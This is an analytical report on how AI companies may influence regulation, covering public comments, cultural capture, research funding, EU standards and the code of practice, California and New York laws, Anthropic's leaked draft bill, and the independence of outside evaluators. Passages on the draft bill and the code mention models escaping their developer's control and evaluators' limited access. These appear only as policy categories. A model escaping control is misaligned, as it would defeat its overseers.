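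Trade associations complicate the comparison because they often speak for the same industry. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, government documents at more than twice the rate, and research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate the evidence that industry supplies.

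The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as the food industry had in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference between the groups. Just 38 organisations (13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations) made 55% of all self-citations. Among research articles alone, universities cited their own work 40% of the time and businesses 16%. However, 64% of the businesses' self-cited articles were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Self-citations on company websites are harder to detect than those in journals, so the count may miss more of the businesses' self-citations.

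Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is good evidence against the obvious version of the accusation, that companies overwhelm officials with studies, but it has less bearing on the other ways companies can use information.

Officials could have found most cited material themselves. The twenty tests are a problem because nobody outside the company can cite them. A developer that described its unpublished results in detail might tell officials more than any university could, but it would add no citations to its comment, and neither would a developer that merely asked officials to trust it. The researchers didn't examine what each citation was for, so their count can't distinguish between these two kinds of comment.

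Adjusting for length also removes part of what worries Wagner, which is the total volume of material that one side can produce. A long business comment takes time to read even if it cites few sources. The sample covers businesses of every kind, not only AI developers, and one regression table lists 26 dockets instead of 40 while still counting all 2,664 comments. Many of the dockets were requests for information that have not yet led to a rule, so the researchers couldn't measure whether any of the evidence changed a policy.

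### Before and after the comments

Officials can acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court.

Much of the influence may occur before the comment period opens. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the EPA's standards for toxic air pollution and covered 90 rulemakings, according to a review in Jotwell. Before the EPA published a proposal, it had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups, a ratio of 120 to 1. In the comment period, industry supplied 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%, or about 20 to 1, so the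 comments alone greatly understate the imbalance.

Changes to the rules after the comment period favoured industry over the public interest by four to one. This might reflect industry's influence, or it might reflect companies' skill at finding errors in rules about their own factories. Industry also sent 20 times as many comments as its opponents, so if the changes were responses to comments at all, it won fewer changes per comment than they did.

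The EPA study counted contacts on older rules in a different industry, so its ratios don't transfer to AI. Its method would work for AI if officials kept the same kind of records. Comparing how many calls, messages and meetings CAISI and the AI Office have with developers and with everyone else would test for information capture more directly than counting the sources in a public comment.

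## Shared outlook, prestige and research funding

Meetings can change how people see an institution, whatever anyone says in them. In November 2009 the US Treasury invited a group of finance bloggers to meet senior officials. One of them, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote that he had left flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to his hosts, and so had been "corrupted, a little". The Treasury gave the bloggers nothing but cookies and did not pay their expenses.

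*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the law professor Kwak (2014), uses American bank regulation to explain cultural capture, which works without payment or threat. In the two decades before the crisis of 2007, regulators generally adopted the positions banks favoured. In 2003 the main regulator of national banks proposed to exempt them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and the great majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the core of its proposal. Kwak accepts that the officials may have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public, but he asks why so many of them came to believe this when the theory was widely contested.

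### Identity, status and relationships

People trust members of their own group more, even when they were assigned to it by chance. Officers in training in the Swiss army, for example, trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of others. Financial regulators often moved to jobs in the industry, so they could easily imagine themselves working there. In 2010 staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook someone for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for a bank regulator.

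People also defer to those of high status, often on subjects where the status is irrelevant. In one experiment, researchers called some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random. Other players then offered the stars more money. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel laureates in economics supported their views. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model could still see that famous people endorsed it.

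Regulators find it harder to act against people they know and will soon see again. Federal offshore oil inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had often grown up in the same towns as the people on the platforms they inspected. Consumer groups can attract attention during a crisis, but few can afford to visit an agency every month afterwards.

### Telling capture from persuasion

For Kwak, cultural capture begins when an official accepts an argument that she would not have accepted, with the same evidence, from someone she neither knew nor admired. Kwak does not object to an industry persuading officials with arguments and evidence.

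Suppose 200 officials read the same memo against a testing rule, half with a famous founder's name on it and half with an unknown analyst's. If 60 of the first hundred agree with it and 40 of the second hundred do, 20 more officials agreed because of the name. This wouldn't prove capture, because the founder may know more than the analyst, and it is sensible to trust an expert on her own subject. The clearest sign of capture would be deference outside that subject, as when officials take a machine learning researcher's word on liability law.

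Kwak doubts that anyone could run such experiments on real regulatory decisions, and he concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. He repeated the concession in a reply to critics, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), reasoning that every regulatory decision has several sufficient explanations. As another symptom, he suggests that an official who holds a view because of the group it associates her with may not respond to offers or to arguments, whereas a bribed official would switch sides for a better offer. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly, and policy stayed the same.

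### Founders, scientists and officials

AI has several features that Kwak thinks make cultural capture more likely. The subject is technically difficult, the industry has high intellectual status, and officials can easily share its stated purposes, such as scientific progress. Status came up as a channel of influence in seven of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. An employee of a European think tank said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another interviewee described executives who dismissed outside experts as outdated and argued that the "builders" of AI really understood it and weren't afraid of it.

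That last claim looks weaker now, since Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run two of the companies building AI, have both told the Senate that AI needs oversight. Their prestige may have won them attention that an academic with the same message would not have received. But prestige can help a founder who wants rules as much as one who doesn't, so evidence that officials admire founders does not show which way policy will move.

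The evidence on identity is weaker. None of the interviewees thought that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak says bank regulators identified with banks, but there were hardly any AI regulators at the time.

The evidence on relationships is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, and few people outside such companies have worked on frontier models, so the same people meet repeatedly at conferences, private dinners and briefings in Washington. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking at a conference with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, a large share had. These circles also include many people who fear AI and want strict rules, so personal ties could pull an official toward either stricter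 or looser regulation.

Companies can also appeal to an official's idea of her job. Kwak contrasts a regulator who sees herself as the steward of efficient markets with one who sees herself as the defender of ordinary people. The AI equivalent might be an official who sees her job as keeping America ahead of China. She will react differently to a developer's complaint about a 30-day review than a colleague who sees himself as a safety inspector. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies regularly invoke a race with China, while lobbyists in Europe appeal to national interests on behalf of local developers.

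Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts that AI poses real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger rules. Officials can still examine the argument about the race, and accepting it is not capture. Their acceptance looks more like a sign of loyalty when they apply the argument selectively, as with the sale of Nvidia's chips to Chinese customers.

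Some writers see a shared outlook in the basic assumptions behind AI policy. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* that the EU's AI Act and similar policies take market assumptions for granted and put growth and innovation ahead of justice. This disagreement is mainly about political values, so records of who met whom could not confirm or refute their argument.

### Company money in AI research

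Officials also take their view of an industry from academics, whom companies can fund. The best-known precedent is tobacco. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies took out advertisements in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They set up a research council that gave universities hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Litigation uncovered the motive behind the funding in 1998.

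Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared this history with technology companies' funding of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched public information, such as professors' websites, for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Professors | Funding known | Had direct company funding at some point | Share |
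|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 | 77 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 83 | 48 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 33 | 19 | 58% |

The share for ethics worries Abdalla and Abdalla in particular, because governments might ask these academics for independent advice. But it is no higher than the share for AI researchers in general, so it is not evidence that companies were targeting ethicists. Another 16 professors with ethics papers had not published enough about their funding to be classified, so the true share lies between 39% and 71%, depending on how many of them had company money.

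Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't show that technology companies intend to influence academia, since tobacco companies' intentions came to light only through lawsuits. They also call their analogy between the two industries imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They argue that funding shapes research even when nobody means it to. A professor who needs a company's grant, for example, has a reason to move towards the company's idea of AI ethics.

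*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) draws on far more research than earlier figures but has less on ethics. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022, roughly five times as many as industry did. Industry-funded papers were three times as likely as other funded papers to be highly cited (12% against 4%), perhaps because company money brings attention or because companies choose strong researchers.

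These counts are a lower bound because they rely on what authors acknowledge, and they end before most of today's frontier models existed. They also leave out researchers' dependence on companies for computing power and access. Universities generally can't afford to train large models, as Wei and colleagues note, so academics who want to study them often have to collaborate with a company. A company that grants access only for certain projects can limit which questions researchers are able to answer without having to influence their conclusions.

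Readers often can't tell which research has industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of prominent social media papers had discernible industry ties, while only one in five disclosed any. When the ties of reviewers and editors were also counted, only one paper in five was likely to have been fully independent of industry. The study covers social media rather than AI, and it doesn't establish whether ties make scientists prominent or prominence attracts ties.

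If company funding does skew research, the effect would probably reach officials through universities. Tran and colleagues found that universities cite far more research in their public comments than businesses do, but companies may have paid for some of that research. Nobody has yet traced the influence of a company grant through a paper to a rule.

### Whom journalists quote

Influence over the press came up in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews. Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news organisations, and some interviewees thought that journalists, like officials, could be won over by status or friendship. Others pointed out that some outlets are very hostile to technology companies.

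Counting sources gives a rough measure of industry's presence in news coverage. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) found that about a third of the sources in British articles on AI came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities. Much of the news that year was about companies' products, and reporters covering a product naturally call its maker. The study also predates ChatGPT. If favourable coverage was meant to make the public trust AI, the November 2026 exit poll suggests that it has not worked in the United States.

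A quotation from a professor who seems independent might help a company more than one from its own spokesman. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recommends that journalists routinely ask scientists whether they have received industry funding or resources.

### Is AI safety a way to avoid regulation?

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use safety techniques to steer governments away from binding rules. They build on work by the law professor Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing software tried to get around copyright law. An AI company might similarly train a model on artificial data and argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data don't describe real people.

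Their argument about frontier AI concerns evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. A company publishes a safety framework promising certain safeguards if its tests reveal a dangerous capability, and describes those tests as rigorous. When lawmakers propose binding duties, the company says the science of testing is too young for detailed legislation. Anthropic made that point about California's SB 1047, and OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that such testing was "nascent". Companies and governments then pay for more research on testing, which makes the voluntary framework look more scientific while legislation is delayed.

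The statements and some of the funding are publicly documented. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped finance an AI Safety Fund that gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has its own grants for university work on evaluations. The two claims about testing are also compatible, because a company can revise its own tests in weeks, whereas a legislature may take years to revise a statute. But the excuse could be made indefinitely, since the science will always be improving.

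Yew and Judge show companies making the argument and governments investing in testing, but they don't identify a lawmaker who dropped a binding duty because of it, so the claim that it changed policy is an inference. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a similar inference when it cites the US testing institute's 2024 research agreements as proof that companies had convinced the government to follow their lead. The institute could have signed them because it had no power to demand access.

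Later events count against the strongest version of the claim. California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Congress for mandatory audits. If the companies meant voluntary testing to replace legislation, they achieved at most a delay. Voluntary testing may still have shaped the laws, which now require much of what the companies already did. Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people, so a law built around those techniques could still be a good one.

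### Are investors paying for the campaign?

Critics accuse two investors in Anthropic of paying people to demand regulation so that they can profit from the rules. They would have little reason to do this if talk of safety mainly helped companies escape regulation. Townhall made the accusation in September 2026, in the column that Claude mostly wrote. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives through his foundation, Good Ventures. David Sacks has made a related complaint about METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

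The column's main example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. According to Townhall, the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups had received money through Tallinn's fund, and Coxon held a Good Ventures scholarship in 2022.

The basic ties are real, and both donors publish their grants. Some of the reported details are less reliable. Townhall says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but the company's 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor. The column also says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, but it gives no source and does not separate research from campaigning.

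Donors to campaigns for AI regulation could plausibly have a financial motive. Suppose a donor owns 1% of a company worth $500 billion and gives $100 million to campaigners. If the rules they win raise the company's value by 2%, his stake gains as much as he gave. But he might make the same donation because he feared AI, and he might have invested in the company because its founders shared that fear.

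The positions of the people Moskovitz funds help distinguish the two explanations. A donor protecting his shares would want campaigners to spare Anthropic. Coxon attacked the whole industry, including Anthropic, which he had just left, shortly before its planned share sale. By Townhall's own account, Anthropic was about to list the backlash against AI as a risk to investors. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, which had received grants from Moskovitz's main grant-making organisation, co-sponsored SB 1047 through its political arm, while Anthropic was asking for a weaker bill.

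There is also little evidence that the money changed policy. Townhall notes that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a new AI agency within days of Coxon's post, but the bill was probably already being drafted, and Congress has not passed it. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First's main fund, which links a developer to the campaign for regulation more directly than anything in the column about Coxon.

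Donors can still shape a debate without instructing anyone. Groups that depend on a few rich people who share an outlook may neglect problems those people don't care about, just as professors may drift towards the questions that companies fund. Townhall doesn't offer the kind of evidence critics would need to show that the donors were protecting Anthropic, such as internal papers like the tobacco companies' or a grant that ended after its recipient opposed the company.

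## Companies drafting the rules: codes, standards and bills

Companies influence rules indirectly through grants and friendships, and more directly when they help write the text, often at lawmakers' request. Legislators can't foresee every test that a new technology will need, so they tend to put a goal in the law and leave the definitions, thresholds and test methods to others.

The EU has done this with product rules since 1985. Its AI Act, for example, requires the risk remaining in a high-risk AI system, such as hiring software, to be "acceptable", but doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 3% of qualified women and 2% of qualified men. It would pass a test that allows a gap of up to two percentage points, but fail one that allows the higher rate to be at most 1.25 times the lower, because 3% is 1.5 times 2%. Whoever chooses between these tests decides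 whether the company may sell the program, although no parliament has voted on either.

A company that lost the argument in parliament can try again when codes and standards are drafted, when fewer journalists and voters are watching. It may also be the only participant that knows whether a proposed test works.

### European technical standards

Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems at the European Commission's request. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The EU uses the term "harmonised standard" for a standard that the Commission requests to support a law.

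Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it receive a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so the authorities have to show that a system breaks the law. Most companies will probably follow the standards to get that protection. For most high-risk systems, the company also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

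The committee's membership is hard to establish, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, mostly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, while most European companies seemed to have one.

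The European Commission cites a different figure. In reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, it referred to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the questionnaire, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Neither source is a full count, since the questionnaire covers only experts who answered and the other figure depends on who advertises their role on LinkedIn. An "independent" could also be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission says it has no official statistics.

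How the committee works may matter more than the numbers. Experts join through national standards bodies, so a multinational can place people from its different offices in several delegations. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries agree with one another, then learned that they had the same line manager. Another, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

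The people describing these tactics were mostly critics, but the committee's own chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, described a similar preference. He said that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. They didn't get this on at least one important point. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, was unsuitable because its idea of risk differed from the Act's, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the new standard.

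Officials have other checks. Seven follow the committee as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the requirements. It can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after citation. However, the Commission says it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements. If two tests both counted as "acceptable", the committee could choose the one that suited its members.

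Standards also tend to regulate a company's procedures more than its results. A standard might list the steps for finding bias in a dataset without limiting how much bias may remain. Shrishak warned that a company could follow every step and still sell a harmful system. This focus on procedure probably favours the companies doing the drafting more than any other feature of standards, because they can guarantee that they will follow a procedure but not that their product will be fair. It also has a legitimate justification, since experts often agree on how to look for a problem before they agree on how much of it to tolerate.

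Companies also gained from the committee's lateness. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on the committee's progress, shows the deadline moving from April 2025 to August 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard on risk management was still a draft out for comment in May. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

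Delaying the standard could also delay the law, so a company on the committee had a reason to raise objections. Nobody has shown that any company objected in order to cause delay. The presentation attributes the delay to technical difficulty, the need for consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. Some of the delay may therefore come from including more people, which critics of industry dominance ask for.

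In October 2025, the standards bodies decided that, to save time, they could skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the earlier public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then address the comments from that consultation in the next version. If an outsider spotted a weak test, it might therefore become law before it was changed, which gives the people who write the first draft even more influence.

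These standards don't cover general-purpose models as such. They affect frontier developers mainly when those companies sell high-risk systems of their own.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

For models like those behind ChatGPT, the AI Act relies on a voluntary code of practice. Companies can sign it to help show that they meet the Act's duties, or show this another way. Signing doesn't give them the presumption of conformity, which they can get only by following harmonised standards.

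The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to chair four working groups and write the code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline.

All participants could comment, but the model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* objects to this kind of unequal access. The separate workshops had a practical justification, because only developers could say whether a proposed test was possible inside their companies. But other participants weren't there, so they couldn't challenge what the developers said.

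Birhane and colleagues claim that the code was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The clearest support is the treatment of large-scale discrimination, which the first draft listed among the risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. By the third draft, those developers could choose whether to consider it.

The final text is somewhat stricter than the word "optional" suggests. Every signatory with a model in the most powerful class must assess four risks:

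- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The company must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it is the first to judge whether any of them is serious enough to count as systemic. A developer that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination doesn't have to do anything more about that risk unless the AI Office disagrees.

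The AI Act supports both sides of this dispute. Its definition of systemic risk mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, which is the critics' best argument. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate against job applicants. An independent expert could have narrowed the list for that reason without pressure from companies.

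The chairs presented the third draft as a streamlined version of the second, with refined commitments, but that description does little to show whether the draft was diluted. The code kept some costly duties, including one to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched and can't find a qualified one. The critics are right about discrimination, but "diluted at each stage" is too sweeping for the code as a whole. Showing that companies caused the change would require matching their comments to the new wording, as anyone can do with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047.

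OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that the final text still required something of developers, although a company may also refuse in the hope of better terms.

### Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

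California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves even more of the drafting to companies. A large developer must publish and follow its own framework for handling catastrophic risk. The law lets each company write its own policies on the required topics, which include how it decides that a capability has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects its models from theft.

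Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a test of how well it can help someone make biological weapons, unless the developer has added specified safeguards. If it releases a model that scores 70% without them, it has broken its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer could raise its limit to 80% before the release. It would have to publish the new framework within 30 days and justify the change, though the state couldn't reject the justification merely because it was weak.

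The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't claim to have run a test that it skipped. These powers are useful, especially because a company could previously break its own safety policy without legal consequences. But they also give developers an incentive to write vague policies, because prosecutors can check a precise limit more easily than a promise to "take appropriate measures".

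The maximum penalty is also small, since $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The threat of embarrassment probably matters more, but it depends on journalists, customers or competitors reading the frameworks closely.

New York's RAISE Act shows more clearly how much a legislature gives up with this approach. The version that passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and replace much of the text with language modelled on California's. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

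Under the first version, a court could have found a release too dangerous even if the developer had fully followed its own policy. Under the final version, the state mostly checks whether the developer has published a policy, followed it and reported its accidents. The technology industry had lobbied against the original bill, and the change clearly helped developers. Hochul could also defend the change on public-interest grounds, because the final law nearly matches California's and companies don't have to write two sets of documents.

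The best argument for letting companies write their own rules is that nobody yet knows the right limits. An official who fixed the 60% figure in a statute might find a year later that the test no longer measured anything. Published frameworks also let officials compare several approaches before choosing one. This works as a first stage of regulation, but a state that never sets its own minimum would let the companies decide what counts as safe.

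### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately to a few congressional offices. The company told Reuters that the draft put into legal language a framework it had published in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced that framework, calls for transparency, independent evaluation and government power to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

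Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model, but only under narrow conditions. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster, defined as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

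Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

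Anthropic had a direct interest in these clauses. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make it suspend its newest models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already in the House. He conceded that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit the shutdown power, because a president could abuse it against a company he disliked. thezvi was harsher, arguing in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was more afraid of rules being used against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone.

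Both can be right. A clause that protects everyone from arbitrary power can also protect one company's revenue, so the draft has to be judged clause by clause.

| Provision in the draft | Effect on Anthropic | Public argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a court can block a model, at Commerce's request | Favourable: harder to stop a release | Guards against political abuse |
| Threshold of $1 billion or 50 people | Favourable: few dangers would qualify | Uses figures from California law |
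| Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Favourable: only Congress could tighten the rules | Predictable rules, less room for abuse |
| Overrides state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Favourable: one set of duties | Less duplicated paperwork |
| A court can also halt a model's internal use | Unfavourable: the power extends beyond public release | Some dangers arise before release |
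| Developers must report a model that breaks out and reaches outside systems | Unfavourable: embarrassing disclosures | Officials learn of escapes early |

The threshold shows how borrowing a definition can change its effect. SB 53 uses the figures to define the disasters that a company's safety framework must address, while Anthropic's draft uses them to define the disasters that must be imminent before a judge can stop a model. A high threshold does little harm in a planning rule, because a company that prepares for a billion-dollar cyberattack will also be better prepared for a smaller one. Under a blocking rule with the same threshold, a model likely to cause $500 million in damage could stay on the market unless another law applied.

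thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints the reply of Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law and that it might be time to reconsider it. He also said that the draft left the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, it might not have prevented the June suspension, although the ban on action by any other agency would at least have given Anthropic's lawyers an argument.

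The ban on federal standards is harder to defend than the court requirement. The Institute for Law & AI's Bullock pointed out that evaluators, who could certify themselves, would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Only Congress could correct this, because state laws on evaluation would be overridden and Commerce could not write standards. Anthropic expects AI to change quickly, so it has little reason to want a statute that officials can't update, other than fear of what those officials would do.

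Anthropic had also written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Few of its critics thought the draft was strong enough to justify overriding the states. Within days of the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino said Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

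No policy has changed yet, so the draft isn't capture under definitions that require an outcome. Companies routinely give legislators suggested text, and Anthropic's draft included some provisions that others praised, such as better access to information for auditors. Publishing the draft was valuable because, over a weekend, readers found weaknesses that an understaffed congressional office might have copied into a bill.

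### Voluntary promises and self-regulation

The White House accord of September 2026 is further from law than a draft bill. Tam counts it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Each of the six signatory companies hires its own auditor and forms its own board committee, and the accord sets no penalty for doing either badly.

The signatories benefit from that freedom and from being able to tell Congress that a law is no longer urgent. The second advantage is limited so far, since OpenAI signed the accord while asking for mandatory audits. The accord may have some legal effect through existing law, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor might face such a case, but only if the administration that negotiated the accord wanted to bring it.

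Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its staff and members publish guidance on safety frameworks and on testing for dangerous capabilities, and members share information about threats. No official has to approve this guidance, but SB 53 requires a developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the Forum is the obvious place for the industry to reach a consensus.

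If the Forum's members agreed that testing a model once before release was enough, each could cite that as best practice in its framework. The attorney general could still enforce whatever the framework promised, but the companies would probably base their promises on the consensus. However, the companies have seen dangerous behaviour that outsiders haven't, and they can update guidance faster than JTC 21 can update a standard. Shared guidance may also improve the practices of the less careful members, particularly if the Forum publishes it and outsiders can criticise it.

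Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful industry body in an essay in the summer of 2026. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

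A body of this kind could pay salaries that a government can't, and its funding would come from industry fees rather than taxes. It could also fine or expel members, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has no legal power over a developer's business. The same powers carry the risk that Stigler described. If every developer had to join before releasing a model, the established companies would have a say in the conditions their future competitors had to meet.

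Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its work. The courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to that supervision. Even so, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, and warns that a similar body for AI without an agency supervising it would be weaker still.

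The United States has no comprehensive law on frontier AI for such a body to enforce, and no agency with the power to overrule the body. Congress would have to provide both before the comparison with FINRA held, and by then the proposal would have lost much of its advantage in speed.

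## Who chooses and pays the outside evaluators

Someone other than the rule-makers has to check that developers follow safety rules. Government institutes do some of this checking, but outside evaluators, private and non-profit, do much of it. Under developer-pays auditing, the company under review chooses and pays its auditor.

Suppose an evaluator has four clients that each pay it $5 million a year, and it spends $18 million of that $20 million on staff and computing. If it reports that one client's model is dangerous and that client leaves, it loses a quarter of its income, and its $2 million surplus becomes a $3 million deficit. The other three clients have also seen what happened. The evaluator can work this out before it writes the report, so no client has to threaten it. An evaluator with 100 such clients would lose only 1% of its income, but there are fewer than 100 frontier developers.

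Paying the bill is only part of a developer's hold over an evaluator. It also controls:

- access, because an evaluator can test only the version that the developer provides. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group that later became the evaluator METR wrote that it could not reliably judge GPT-4's risky capabilities without testing the final version and fine-tuning the model itself;
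- time, as when METR wrote in 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short period;
- scope, since a company can invite tests for biological weapons and never mention how its managers treat safety staff;
- publication. METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of its report on GPT-5, which it said was true of no other report on its website.

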